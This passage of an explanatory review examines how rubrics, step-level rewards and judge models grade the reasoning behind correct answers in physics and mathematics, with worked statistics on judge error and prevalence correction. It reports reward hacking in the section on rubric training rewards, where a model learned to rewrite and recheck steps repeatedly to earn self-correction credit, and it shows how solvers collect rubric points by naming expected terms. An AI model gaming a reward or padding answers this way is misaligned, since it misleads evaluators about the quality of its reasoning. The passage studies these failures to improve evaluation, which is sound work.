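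The process score also depends on how the judge treats steps that follow from an error. Suppose the judge divides the free-fall solution into three steps: the block falls freely through 5 m, v² = 2gh = 98, and v = 9.9 m/s. If the judge marks only the first step wrong, the score is 2/3. If it also marks the second wrong because that step depends on the first, the score is 1/3.

A model's average answer score and average process score don't show how often it reached a right answer by bad reasoning. A model that averages 50% on both might have reasoned perfectly on every problem it got right and earned no process credit on the rest, or the reverse. To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to count the solutions with a correct answer and a low process score.

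The low answer scores also call for some caution, because faulty questions and grading caused many of the apparent failures in the six physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues audited. PhysElite was not one of the six, so it is unclear how much the same problem affects it.

### FrontierScience and the reward for familiar phrases

FrontierScience grades its research questions by adding up rubric points, with a pass mark of seven out of ten. In a sample question about waves in a plasma, six of the items are worth one point each, so a solver could get three of them wrong and still pass. Most of these items require a particular intermediate formula. A grader can check this fairly objectively, but a solution can state a formula without deriving it. The judge model, GPT-5, returns only the total, so the score doesn't show which items the solution met.

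GPT-5.2 scored 25% on these questions, tying with GPT-5 for the best score at launch. It scored 18% at a lower setting for reasoning effort. These results are from December 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

For questions that call for an explanation, rubric items award partial credit. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes a chemistry example about dye molecules. One item gives a full point to a solution that describes a certain reaction and explains what controls its products, and half a point to one that only "mentions" the reaction.

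A solver can therefore collect points by naming what the grader expects. In the same example, the full-mark descriptions for two other items concern rings with 16 or 17 shared electrons. The published extract from a sample answer discusses rings with 18, 20 and 22, in general terms that would apply to many dyes, yet the answer earned half a point for each item. A solution that earned half marks throughout would get five out of ten, which isn't enough to pass, but those five points could turn a weak score into a respectable average.

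Checks on individual words make this easier. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026), a benchmark of questions about physical scenes, uses a judge model to decide whether an explanation mentions the objects and quantities in a reference diagram of causes. The free-fall solution would do well on such a check because it mentions the block, gravity, the height and the speed. The benchmark separately scores whether the explanation gets the causal links right, which is much harder to do by listing terms. A rubric writer can do the same by replacing "mentions conservation of energy" with "equates the potential energy lost to the kinetic energy gained".

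### Graphs of dependent steps

A flat checklist treats every step as independent, but later steps in a derivation depend on earlier ones. A solver who reaches a late result may not have written down every step before it, and the checklist deducts points for each missing step.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, deal with this by turning each reference solution into a graph. Every key formula is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from one formula to another if the second derives from the first. When a solution contains one of the reference formulas, it also gets credit for every formula that leads to it. If F is the set of all the formulas, M the set that appears in the solution and Anc(M) the set from which those derive, the score is

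S = |M ∪ Anc(M)| / |F|,

where the vertical bars mean the number of formulas in a set.

Suppose the question asks for the block's final speed and its time of descent. The reference solution finds the acceleration (4.9 m/s²), the distance (10 m), the speed (9.9 m/s) and the time (2.0 s), in that order. In the graph, the acceleration and the distance each have arrows to the speed and the time, but no arrow connects the speed with the time. The table compares grading by this graph with a checklist and with a cruder method, which credits everything listed before the last result the solver got right.

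| Solution | Checklist | Credit for everything before | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four results | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Only the time, 2.0 s | 1/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the speed, by conservation of energy | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the acceleration and the distance | 2/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Free fall: speed 9.9 m/s, time 1.0 s | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Under the graph, the solver who found only the time gets credit for the acceleration and the distance but not for the speed, which is sensible because the speed has no bearing on the time. The graph is also fairer than the checklist to the solver who used conservation of energy.

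But it gives the free-fall solver the same 3/4, with credit for an acceleration and a distance that this solver got wrong. The solver who found both correctly gets less. Zhao and colleagues justify the extra credit by saying that the later formula logically requires the earlier ones. This is true only if the reference route is the only one and the solver followed a valid route. The score also does not penalize false formulas.

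The problem is worse when a question has a single answer. Zhao and colleagues require every formula in the graph to lead to a final answer, so a solution that contains the right final formula automatically gets 100%. Their step score can show how far a model got before failing, but it can't detect an unjustified correct answer. They prove that theirs is the only scoring policy that meets three conditions. One of these conditions is that a matched formula earns credit for its prerequisites, so the proof assumes that this credit is deserved.

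A program, rather than a judge model, checks whether two formulas match. It assigns random values to all but one of the variables, solves both equations for the remaining one and compares the results, and it repeats this several times. For 70 solutions, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.346 with experts' marks, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. That is weak agreement, but better than that of a judge model that gave only 0 or 1 (0.294) and an older step-by-step method (0.213).

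In the original results, GPT-5 at its highest setting got 29.4% of final answers and 54.1% of steps right. These figures are probably too low, since the newer GPT-5.6-Sol got 94.6% of final answers right after Ansari and colleagues corrected the grading and the questions.

*The Illusion of What If* describes a different method, also called PRISM, that draws the graph from the model's own response. A judge then checks whether each causal link is valid. The graph of the free-fall solution might include the link "the slope is frictionless, so the block is in free fall", which the judge could mark as invalid. This method gives no credit for steps the solver never took, but it depends on a model to draw the graph correctly.

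### Rubrics as training rewards

Rubrics can also supply the reward when a model learns by trial and error. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the free-fall solution gets the same reward as the energy argument, and training makes both more likely. A rubric that also scores the reasoning can give the free-fall solution a lower reward.

Lilienthal and colleagues built withholding into the reward for their two small physics models. The score is

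r = 0.50a + 0.15p + 0.10u + 0.15q + 0.08f,

where a is for the answer, p for the physical principle, u for the unit, q for the reasoning and f for the format, each between 0 and 1. The judge may not give full credit for the answer if the reasoning is invalid. If q = 0, the total is also multiplied by 0.6.

If the judge gives the free-fall solution half credit for its answer and none for its principle or reasoning, the reward is 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.26, before a small deduction for length. A solver with the right principle and valid reasoning but a miscalculated answer gets 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.48.

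This reward didn't produce more correct answers than a simpler one that scored only format and the answer. Gemma 4 reached 17.8% with the rubric and 18.3% without it, while Molmo 2 reached 4.9% with it and 8.5% without it. The rubric result for Molmo 2 varied widely between training runs. Since these figures count only final answers, they don't show whether the rubric improved the reasoning.

**The Rubric Reward Model.** Yuan and colleagues aimed their rubrics at the six kinds of error they had found in mathematical solutions. They built the reward in four stages:

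1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric for each training problem. The rubric must check that operations are valid, that the evidence is enough for a general claim, and that each step has an explicit link to the next. The researchers drop problems on which Gemini's own answer disagrees with the reference.
2. Gemini uses the rubrics to score several solutions to each problem from 0 to 10.
3. A small model, the Rubric Reward Model, learns to predict these scores. Its own reward is 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10, so predicting 7 when Gemini gave 9 earns 0.8.
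4. The Rubric Reward Model scores each attempt by the model in training, and that score, divided by ten, is the reward.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B this way and another with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They compared the two by Pass@N, the share of questions for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. In the *verified* version, an attempt succeeds only if Gemini also finds its reasoning sound. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts at each, the results were:

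| Training reward | Correct answer at least once | Correct and verified at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric | 83.9% | 62.6% |

The verified score rose by 35.9 percentage points, or about 11 questions. Pass@1,024 is a generous measure because a model needs only one good solution in 1,024 attempts, and a judge that occasionally misses errors has many chances to accept a flawed one. A high score therefore doesn't show that any single solution is reliable.

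Rubric training also changed the kinds of flaws in the reasoning behind correct answers. Unexplained jumps to a correct expression fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer became more common.

The human labels show a smaller overall improvement. People found flaws in 152 of 403 correct solutions from the model trained on answers (38%) and in 153 of 457 from the model trained on rubrics (33%). The rubrics seem to have been much better at removing blatant jumps than at making solutions free of error. In a comparison of scoring methods, 17.6% of solutions with a perfect rubric score of 10 were flawed, compared with 98.2% of those that scored 0.

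Using models to write the rubrics saves expert time, but it limits the method to problems that those models can solve. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the reward model stays fixed while the model in training improves, so the reward model may score a new kind of valid argument too low.

**Rewards for individual steps.** A single score for the whole solution rewards or penalises all its steps together. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this gives a step the wrong signal. They took 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and had each step judged separately. Half of the solutions with a correct answer, 194 of 388, contained at least one wrong step. Of the steps in those 388 solutions, 18.2% were wrong but would be rewarded. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would be penalised.

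Their method attaches each rubric item to the step it concerns. Items for good practice share 0.8 points, items for known mistakes share −1.0, and items for valuable extras, such as checking the answer another way, share 1.0. Suppose the rubric for the block has two items for good practice and two for known mistakes. The step with the free-fall claim would get −1.0 / 2 = −0.5, and a clearly set out calculation later in the same solution would get 0.8 / 2 = +0.4. The method then compares each step's score with the scores for the same step in other attempts, so a step done equally well in every attempt has no effect. It adds this signal to the usual reward for a correct answer.

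The comparison matches steps across attempts by number, which is a weakness when solvers take different routes. In step 2, one solver might find the distance along the slope while another cancels the mass.

Xie and colleagues' method for making their 16,000 rubrics has a similar gap. GPT-5 attempted each problem several times, and the researchers sorted the attempts into successes and failures by final answer alone. GPT-5 then compared the two groups to work out what separated them. An attempt like the free-fall solution would count as a success, and its method could end up in the rubric as good practice.

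The new reward still did better than an earlier one that gave each solution a single rubric score. On AIME 2025, the share of attempts with a correct answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. After training, the researchers found no wrong steps in any solution with a correct answer. That would be a large change for a model family in which half of such solutions had contained an error. The result needs confirming on a larger set because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions.

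The earlier reward also shows how a model can exploit a rubric. The rubric gave credit for visible self-correction and checking, so the model learned to produce more of both. In 48.1% of its attempts on AIME 2025, it rewrote and rechecked the same steps repeatedly, often without finishing. The step-level reward lowered this to 26.5%. Xie and colleagues argue that their method removes the incentive, since rubric points can't affect the part of the reward that depends on the answer. But the model still receives the sum of the two parts, so extra rubric points still increase its total reward.

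## How well people and models detect flawed reasoning behind a correct answer

A rubric can deduct marks for a false step only if the grader notices it. Graders usually look less hard for mistakes when the final answer is correct, because they lack the warning that a wrong answer would give. They can also wrongly flag a sound solution.

### Measuring a grader

Suppose a judge model grades 100 solutions to the block problem, all with the correct answer, 9.9 m/s. Eighty use conservation of energy and 20 use free fall. The judge flags 15 of the free-fall solutions and 8 of the energy solutions as containing an error.

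- *Sensitivity* is the share of flawed solutions that the grader flags: 15/20 = 75%.
- *Specificity* is the share of sound solutions that the grader passes: 72/80 = 90%. The other 10% are false alarms.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity: 82.5%.
- *Error localisation* is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader also names the faulty step. If the judge blamed the rounding, not the free fall, in 5 of its 15 correct flags, its score is 10/20 = 50%.

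Ordinary accuracy is misleading when most solutions are sound. If 80 of 100 solutions are sound, a judge that passed them all would be 80% accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing. Sensitivity alone can also mislead. In an experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 97% of flawed physics solutions, but it also flagged 92% of the sound ones.

### Spoiled solutions that keep the right answer

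Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether models that can solve a problem can also grade it. They took sound solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and spoiled them in four ways without changing the final answer:

- They removed a premise from the question, so that the solution uses information the question never gave.
- They shuffled the steps.
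- They deleted an essential step.
- They had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, replace the reasoning with a circular argument.

The researchers checked all 1,001 spoiled problems and solutions by hand. Nine models then graded them from 0 to 3. A grade of 3 meant no flaws, and any lower grade counted as detecting the flaw. The researchers also recruited 195 adults in the United States, who solved some problems and graded solutions to others using the same instructions as the models.

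| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Pass a sound solution | 90.5–96.6% | 83.1% |
| Reject a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Reject a spoiled solution with the right answer | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 scored lowest on the spoiled solutions, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, and GPT-5 scored 51.6%. People were only about 6 percentage points worse at grading spoiled solutions than at solving problems.

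The people graded only grade-school problems, however, while the models also graded harder competition problems, on which they did worse. People also raised more false alarms. Combining the second and fourth rows gives people a balanced accuracy of about 79%, compared with 71–74% for GPT-5 and 87–90% for Claude Fable 5. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was therefore a better grader than these volunteers, even though its set was harder.

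Models usually detected circular arguments, but all nine did poorly when a step was missing, and people were close to chance on these cases. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops without showing the subtraction of the last 15 miles. DeepSeek-R1's output mentioned the omission but treated it as acceptable, on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".

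*LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, describes judge models filling gaps in a similar way. In one solution, a model derived a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the judge models accepted it.

Some of these verdicts reflect leniency more than a failure to notice flaws. Many teachers would let Henry's solver leave out one subtraction, and a shuffled solution still contains the whole argument. One of the "circular" solutions concerns a boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It invents a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also states that 20 is the only number that adds up to 60 with its double. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks because of that statement, which is true and easy to check. However, the instructions included a shuffled solution that got only one mark out of three,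 so models that gave shuffled solutions full marks did not follow that standard.

### Does the right answer cause the mistake?

Sun and colleagues think that models have an "answer confirmation bias", in which a model often solves the problem itself, sees that the answers match, and then overlooks or excuses faults in the working. The models' traces fit this description, but another model classified them, and it agreed with a human reader only about three quarters of the time.

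The researchers also tested four open-weight models, whose internal workings they could inspect. They took spoiled solutions that a model had passed and added one to the final answer, changing nothing else. The model then rejected 51% to 87% of them. In another version, they kept the original text and replaced only the model's internal representation of the answer with the one from the altered solution. This reversed 52% to 86% of the verdicts.

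These results show that the answer strongly affects the verdict, but they don't show that a correct answer hides the original flaw. Adding one to the answer creates a second error, because the new number no longer follows from the working. A grader could therefore correctly reject the altered solution without noticing the missing step.

Reward models that score individual steps have a similar weakness. One such model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, rejected 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of the spoiled ones, and 49% of those with a missing step. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training labels may be partly responsible. To avoid paying people to label steps, developers often have a model continue the solution from each step many times and score the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A strong model can repair a gap as it continues, so a faulty step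 may get a good score.

### Giving the grader the reference answer

Yeadon and colleagues isolated the answer's influence more cleanly by keeping each solution fixed and changing only what the grader was told about the answer. They used their 237 solutions to hard physics questions, of which 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but contained a false step. Eight judge models had to decide whether each solution contained a false step and, if so, identify the first one.

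The judges graded the solutions without a reference answer, then with one described as unverified, and then with one described as known to be correct. In the last case, the prompt also warned that a solution with the right answer could contain an earlier false step.

| Average of eight judges | No reference answer | Unverified answer | Answer known to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.796 |
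| Named the right step | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.379 |

The reference answer raised the judges' sensitivity to flawed reasoning, but nearly all the improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, where sensitivity rose by 0.299. In the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, sensitivity fell from about 0.52 to 0.44. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 0.196 to a rise of 0.030, so the reference answer may have made no difference in these cases, but there is no sign that it helped.

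A simple program shows why the overall score is misleading. Suppose it flags a solution only when the final answer differs from the reference. It catches the 83 solutions with wrong answers and misses the 24 others with errors, so its sensitivity is 83/107 = 0.776. It never flags a sound solution, so its specificity is 1. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

(0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888.

The program scores higher than Claude Fable 5, the best judge without the reference answer, which scored 0.844. But the program doesn't read the reasoning, so it can't detect any unjustified correct answers. When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at solutions with correct answers, the judges' average balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it.

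For each solution with a wrong answer, the researchers then gave seven of the judges that same answer as the correct reference. The share of these solutions that the judges flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true reference and 0.389 lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact false step without a reference. In 98 of those cases, it passed the solution after seeing the false reference.

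Conversely, when the researchers paired 50 sound solutions with another model's wrong answer, the share that the judges flagged as flawed rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of these new false alarms, the judge placed the error in the middle of the solution rather than in the conclusion, in effect inventing a mistake that would explain the mismatch.

False reference answers also misled stronger judges. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no reference, but only 19% when it had a false reference that matched them. Judges can reasonably give weight to a certified answer, but reference answers are sometimes wrong, as some in Humanity's Last Exam were. If a model reproduces a wrong reference answer, a judge may approve its bad reasoning too.

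### Agreeing on whether there is an error, and where

Human experts disagree about errors too. In a pilot study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently review the same 18 solutions. Any two of them agreed:

- 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct
- 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error
- 43% of the time on exactly which step was the first false one, or 64% if adjacent steps count as agreement

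Judge models' low scores for locating errors therefore partly reflect uncertain labels. For 19 flawed solutions, the physicists, a separate review by two models and the final label all identified the same step. When the judges weren't shown the reference answer, they named the right step 38% of the time on these solutions, compared with 26% on all flawed solutions. Even on these 19, they usually missed the error or blamed the wrong step.

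Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers should check whether a judge found the real flaw in a bad solution, as well as whether it rejected the solution, because a judge that relies on a rule of thumb may fail on harder problems. The invented errors in the false-answer experiment support this. A judge that compares answers and then makes up a faulty step would get credit for every wrong answer it rejected, but it would be useless for finding errors behind correct answers.

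### Students who get the right answer by a wrong rule

Automated tutors face the same problem with students. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied 20,964 responses to 15 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Each student chose an answer and wrote a short explanation. In 343 responses (1.6%), the answer was correct but human raters judged the explanation flawed.

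Some students answer the question (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 to get 3, then making the result negative because the question contains negative numbers. This gives −3, which is correct. The same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is +3.

This question and one about equivalent fractions accounted for 71% of the 343 cases. The researchers recommend that question writers try common mistaken rules on their numbers, and change the numbers if a rule happens to give the correct answer. In this question, swapping the 8 and the 5 would have been enough to expose the mistaken rule.

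Two small models that the researchers trained on the students' responses separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but each detected fewer than 58% of the misconceptions behind correct answers. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training, detected 84% of them and accepted 94% of the sound explanations. The researchers calculate that it would still raise about 4.3 false alarms for each misconception it detected.

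That figure appears to apply the 6% false-alarm rate to all other responses, including wrong answers, which an answer key can remove first. Among correct answers alone, the same rates give about 2.6 false alarms per misconception.

In a follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) tested Gemma 4 26B, which is small enough to run on consumer hardware. Given a mark scheme that described the expected reasoning, the model also caught 84% of the misconceptions but wrongly flagged 18% of the sound explanations, or about eight false alarms for each correct detection. Without the mark scheme, it caught just as many misconceptions but wrongly flagged 25% of the sound explanations.

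The students' explanations averaged only 16 words, so some were too short to judge. The researchers gave the model a separate category, "needs clarification", for correct answers with unclear explanations. They propose that a tutor respond to these answers with a follow-up question, such as a similar problem on which the suspected rule gives a wrong answer. They have not yet tried these questions on students. An evaluator could do the same with a language model, for example by asking the free-fall solver for the time of descent.

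### Why detection rates vary

The table below compares how well judges detected flawed solutions that reached correct answers. The shortcut figures, which come from Ren and colleagues' panel of three models, also include solutions with wrong answers.

| Judge | What it graded | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics solutions by a small model | 97% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Students' explanations | 84% | 94% |
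| Claude Fable 5 | Spoiled mathematics solutions | 83% | 90–97% |
| Panel of three models | Shortcuts on hard science problems | 61% | 83% |
| Average of eight judges, no reference answer | Hard physics solutions | 52% | 66% |

The first row comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose judge caught 295 of 304 flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 93 of 555 sound ones. It may have done so well because a much weaker model had written the solutions, or because its prompt described the kinds of error to look for. The human annotators could also consult language models, which may have brought their labels closer to the judge's.

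Detection also depends on difficulty. The panel caught 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. Ren and colleagues found that the remaining errors in physics and chemistry occurred mostly because the judges could not redo the expert work, such as calculating the percentage of metal by mass in an alternative compound.

Judges also differ in strictness. On one sample of 300 solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each flagged about 26%, but GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. A published rate of flawed reasoning can therefore depend heavily on which model judged the solutions.

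### Why many flags are wrong

As with the hospital calculations, even a fairly specific judge can raise more false alarms than correct flags if most solutions are sound. The panel caught 63 of the 103 solutions that experts had labelled as shortcuts (61%), and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 others (17%). Suppose someone uses it on 1,000 solutions, of which 20% rely on a shortcut:

| | Shortcut | No shortcut | Total |
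|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 122 | 136 | 258 |
| Passed | 78 | 664 | 742 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only 122 of the 258 flags, or 47%, are right. In general, if p is the share of solutions that use a shortcut (the prevalence),

share of flags that are right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × p′], where p′ = 1 − p.

With the same panel, the share of flagged solutions that used a shortcut is 16% when the prevalence of shortcuts is 5%, and 78% when it is 50%. A flag is therefore a reason to recheck a solution, but not enough to reject it. A pass isn't conclusive either, since 78 of the 742 solutions that the panel passed in this example used a shortcut.

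### Correcting the estimated prevalence

The panel flagged 25.8% of the solutions in the example, although only 20% used a shortcut. If q is the share flagged, it consists of correct flags and false alarms:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, p = (0.258 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.61 + 0.83 − 1) = 0.088 / 0.44 = 0.20, which is the true prevalence.

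Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models that grade responses as correct or incorrect. In one of its examples, the judge accepts 30% of incorrect responses, so a model that got everything wrong would score 30% without the correction.

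The correction also casts doubt on the claim by Ren and colleagues that their shortcut rates are lower bounds. Their panel undercounted shortcuts on the labelled solutions, where it missed 40 and raised 32 false alarms. But with the same error rates, it would overcount whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions use a shortcut. In the example above, there are 136 false alarms and 78 misses, so the uncorrected rate is too high.

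The formula can fail badly if the judge's error rates were measured on a different kind of problem. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems. Putting q = 0.022 into the formula with the panel's error rates gives an impossible prevalence of −34%. The panel's false-alarm rate on easy problems must therefore be far below the 17% measured on hard ones. The 17% may also be too high for hard problems in general, because the labelled sample contained extra solutions that looked suspicious.

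A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. The panel flagged 12.3% of Kimi-K3's solutions, which again gives a negative prevalence estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore distinguishes between measuring these rates once for all models and measuring them separately for each model.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that the error rates are estimated from a limited set of human labels. If the panel's specificity were 78% instead of 83%, the same 25.8% of flags would imply a prevalence of about 10%. If it were 88%, the prevalence would be about 28%. The uncertainty grows as the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, approaches zero. For the average physics judge on solutions with correct answers, the denominator is only about 0.17, so a change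 of one percentage point in q moves the estimate by almost six points.

### A procedure for grading the reasoning

These results suggest that one grader should judge the reasoning without seeing the reference answer, while a separate program compares the final answers. The grader can still have a rubric, as long as it leaves out the final number. Hiding the reference answer prevents an incorrect one from changing the verdict, but doesn't fully remove the bias, because a strong model can work out the answer itself.

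Hiding the solution's own conclusion doesn't seem to solve this. Yeadon and colleagues showed the judges one step at a time, with later steps hidden. Average balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614, and the judges identified the flawed step less often. This may be partly because each extra verdict is another chance for a false alarm.

Evaluators can have the grader record a verdict, then show it the reference answer and ask for a second verdict. In the physics experiment, this order gave the best error localisation of any condition, 0.418. But seeing the answer also led judges to withdraw flags they had rightly placed on solutions with the right answer. Evaluators should therefore keep the first verdict when the solution's answer is right, and use the second mainly to locate errors behind wrong answers.

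The next step is to report results for correct answers separately. A single score for all solutions gives a judge credit for comparing answers, as the program that scored 0.888 does. Sensitivity and specificity among solutions with correct answers show whether the judge can find the errors that answer-only grading misses. Evaluators can also test how far a judge depends on the reference answer by changing that answer, keeping the solution the same, and checking whether the verdict changes.

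Each flag should name the faulty step and explain what is wrong with it. A second reader can then check that claim, which takes much less time than regrading the whole solution. Experts often disagree about which step was the first false one, so the second reader should accept the flag if the named error is real, even if someone else would have chosen an earlier step. If the solution omits too much to judge, the grader should mark it as unclear and, where possible, ask the model a follow-up question.

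Finally, experts should audit a random sample of the solutions that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. If a is the share of audited flags that the experts confirm, and m is the share of audited passes in which they find a flaw, then

p = a × q + m × (1 − q).

Ren and colleagues used this method with their earlier judge, which flagged about 13% of physics solutions by three strong models. Experts confirmed 54% of the flags and found shortcuts in 17% of the solutions the judge had passed, so the estimated prevalence of shortcuts was 0.54 × 0.13 + 0.17 × 0.87, or about 22%. Two thirds of the estimated shortcuts were in solutions the judge had passed, so an audit of the flags alone would have missed them.

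Suppose the judge flags 258 of 1,000 correct solutions, and experts read 100 flagged and 100 passed ones without knowing the judge's verdicts. If they find flaws in 47 of the flagged solutions and 11 of the passed ones, the estimated share of correct solutions with flawed reasoning is 0.47 × 0.258 + 0.11 × 0.742 = 20%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. That margin covers only sampling error. Experts can also disagree about whether a solution contains an error, so at least two should read each one, with a third to settle disputes.
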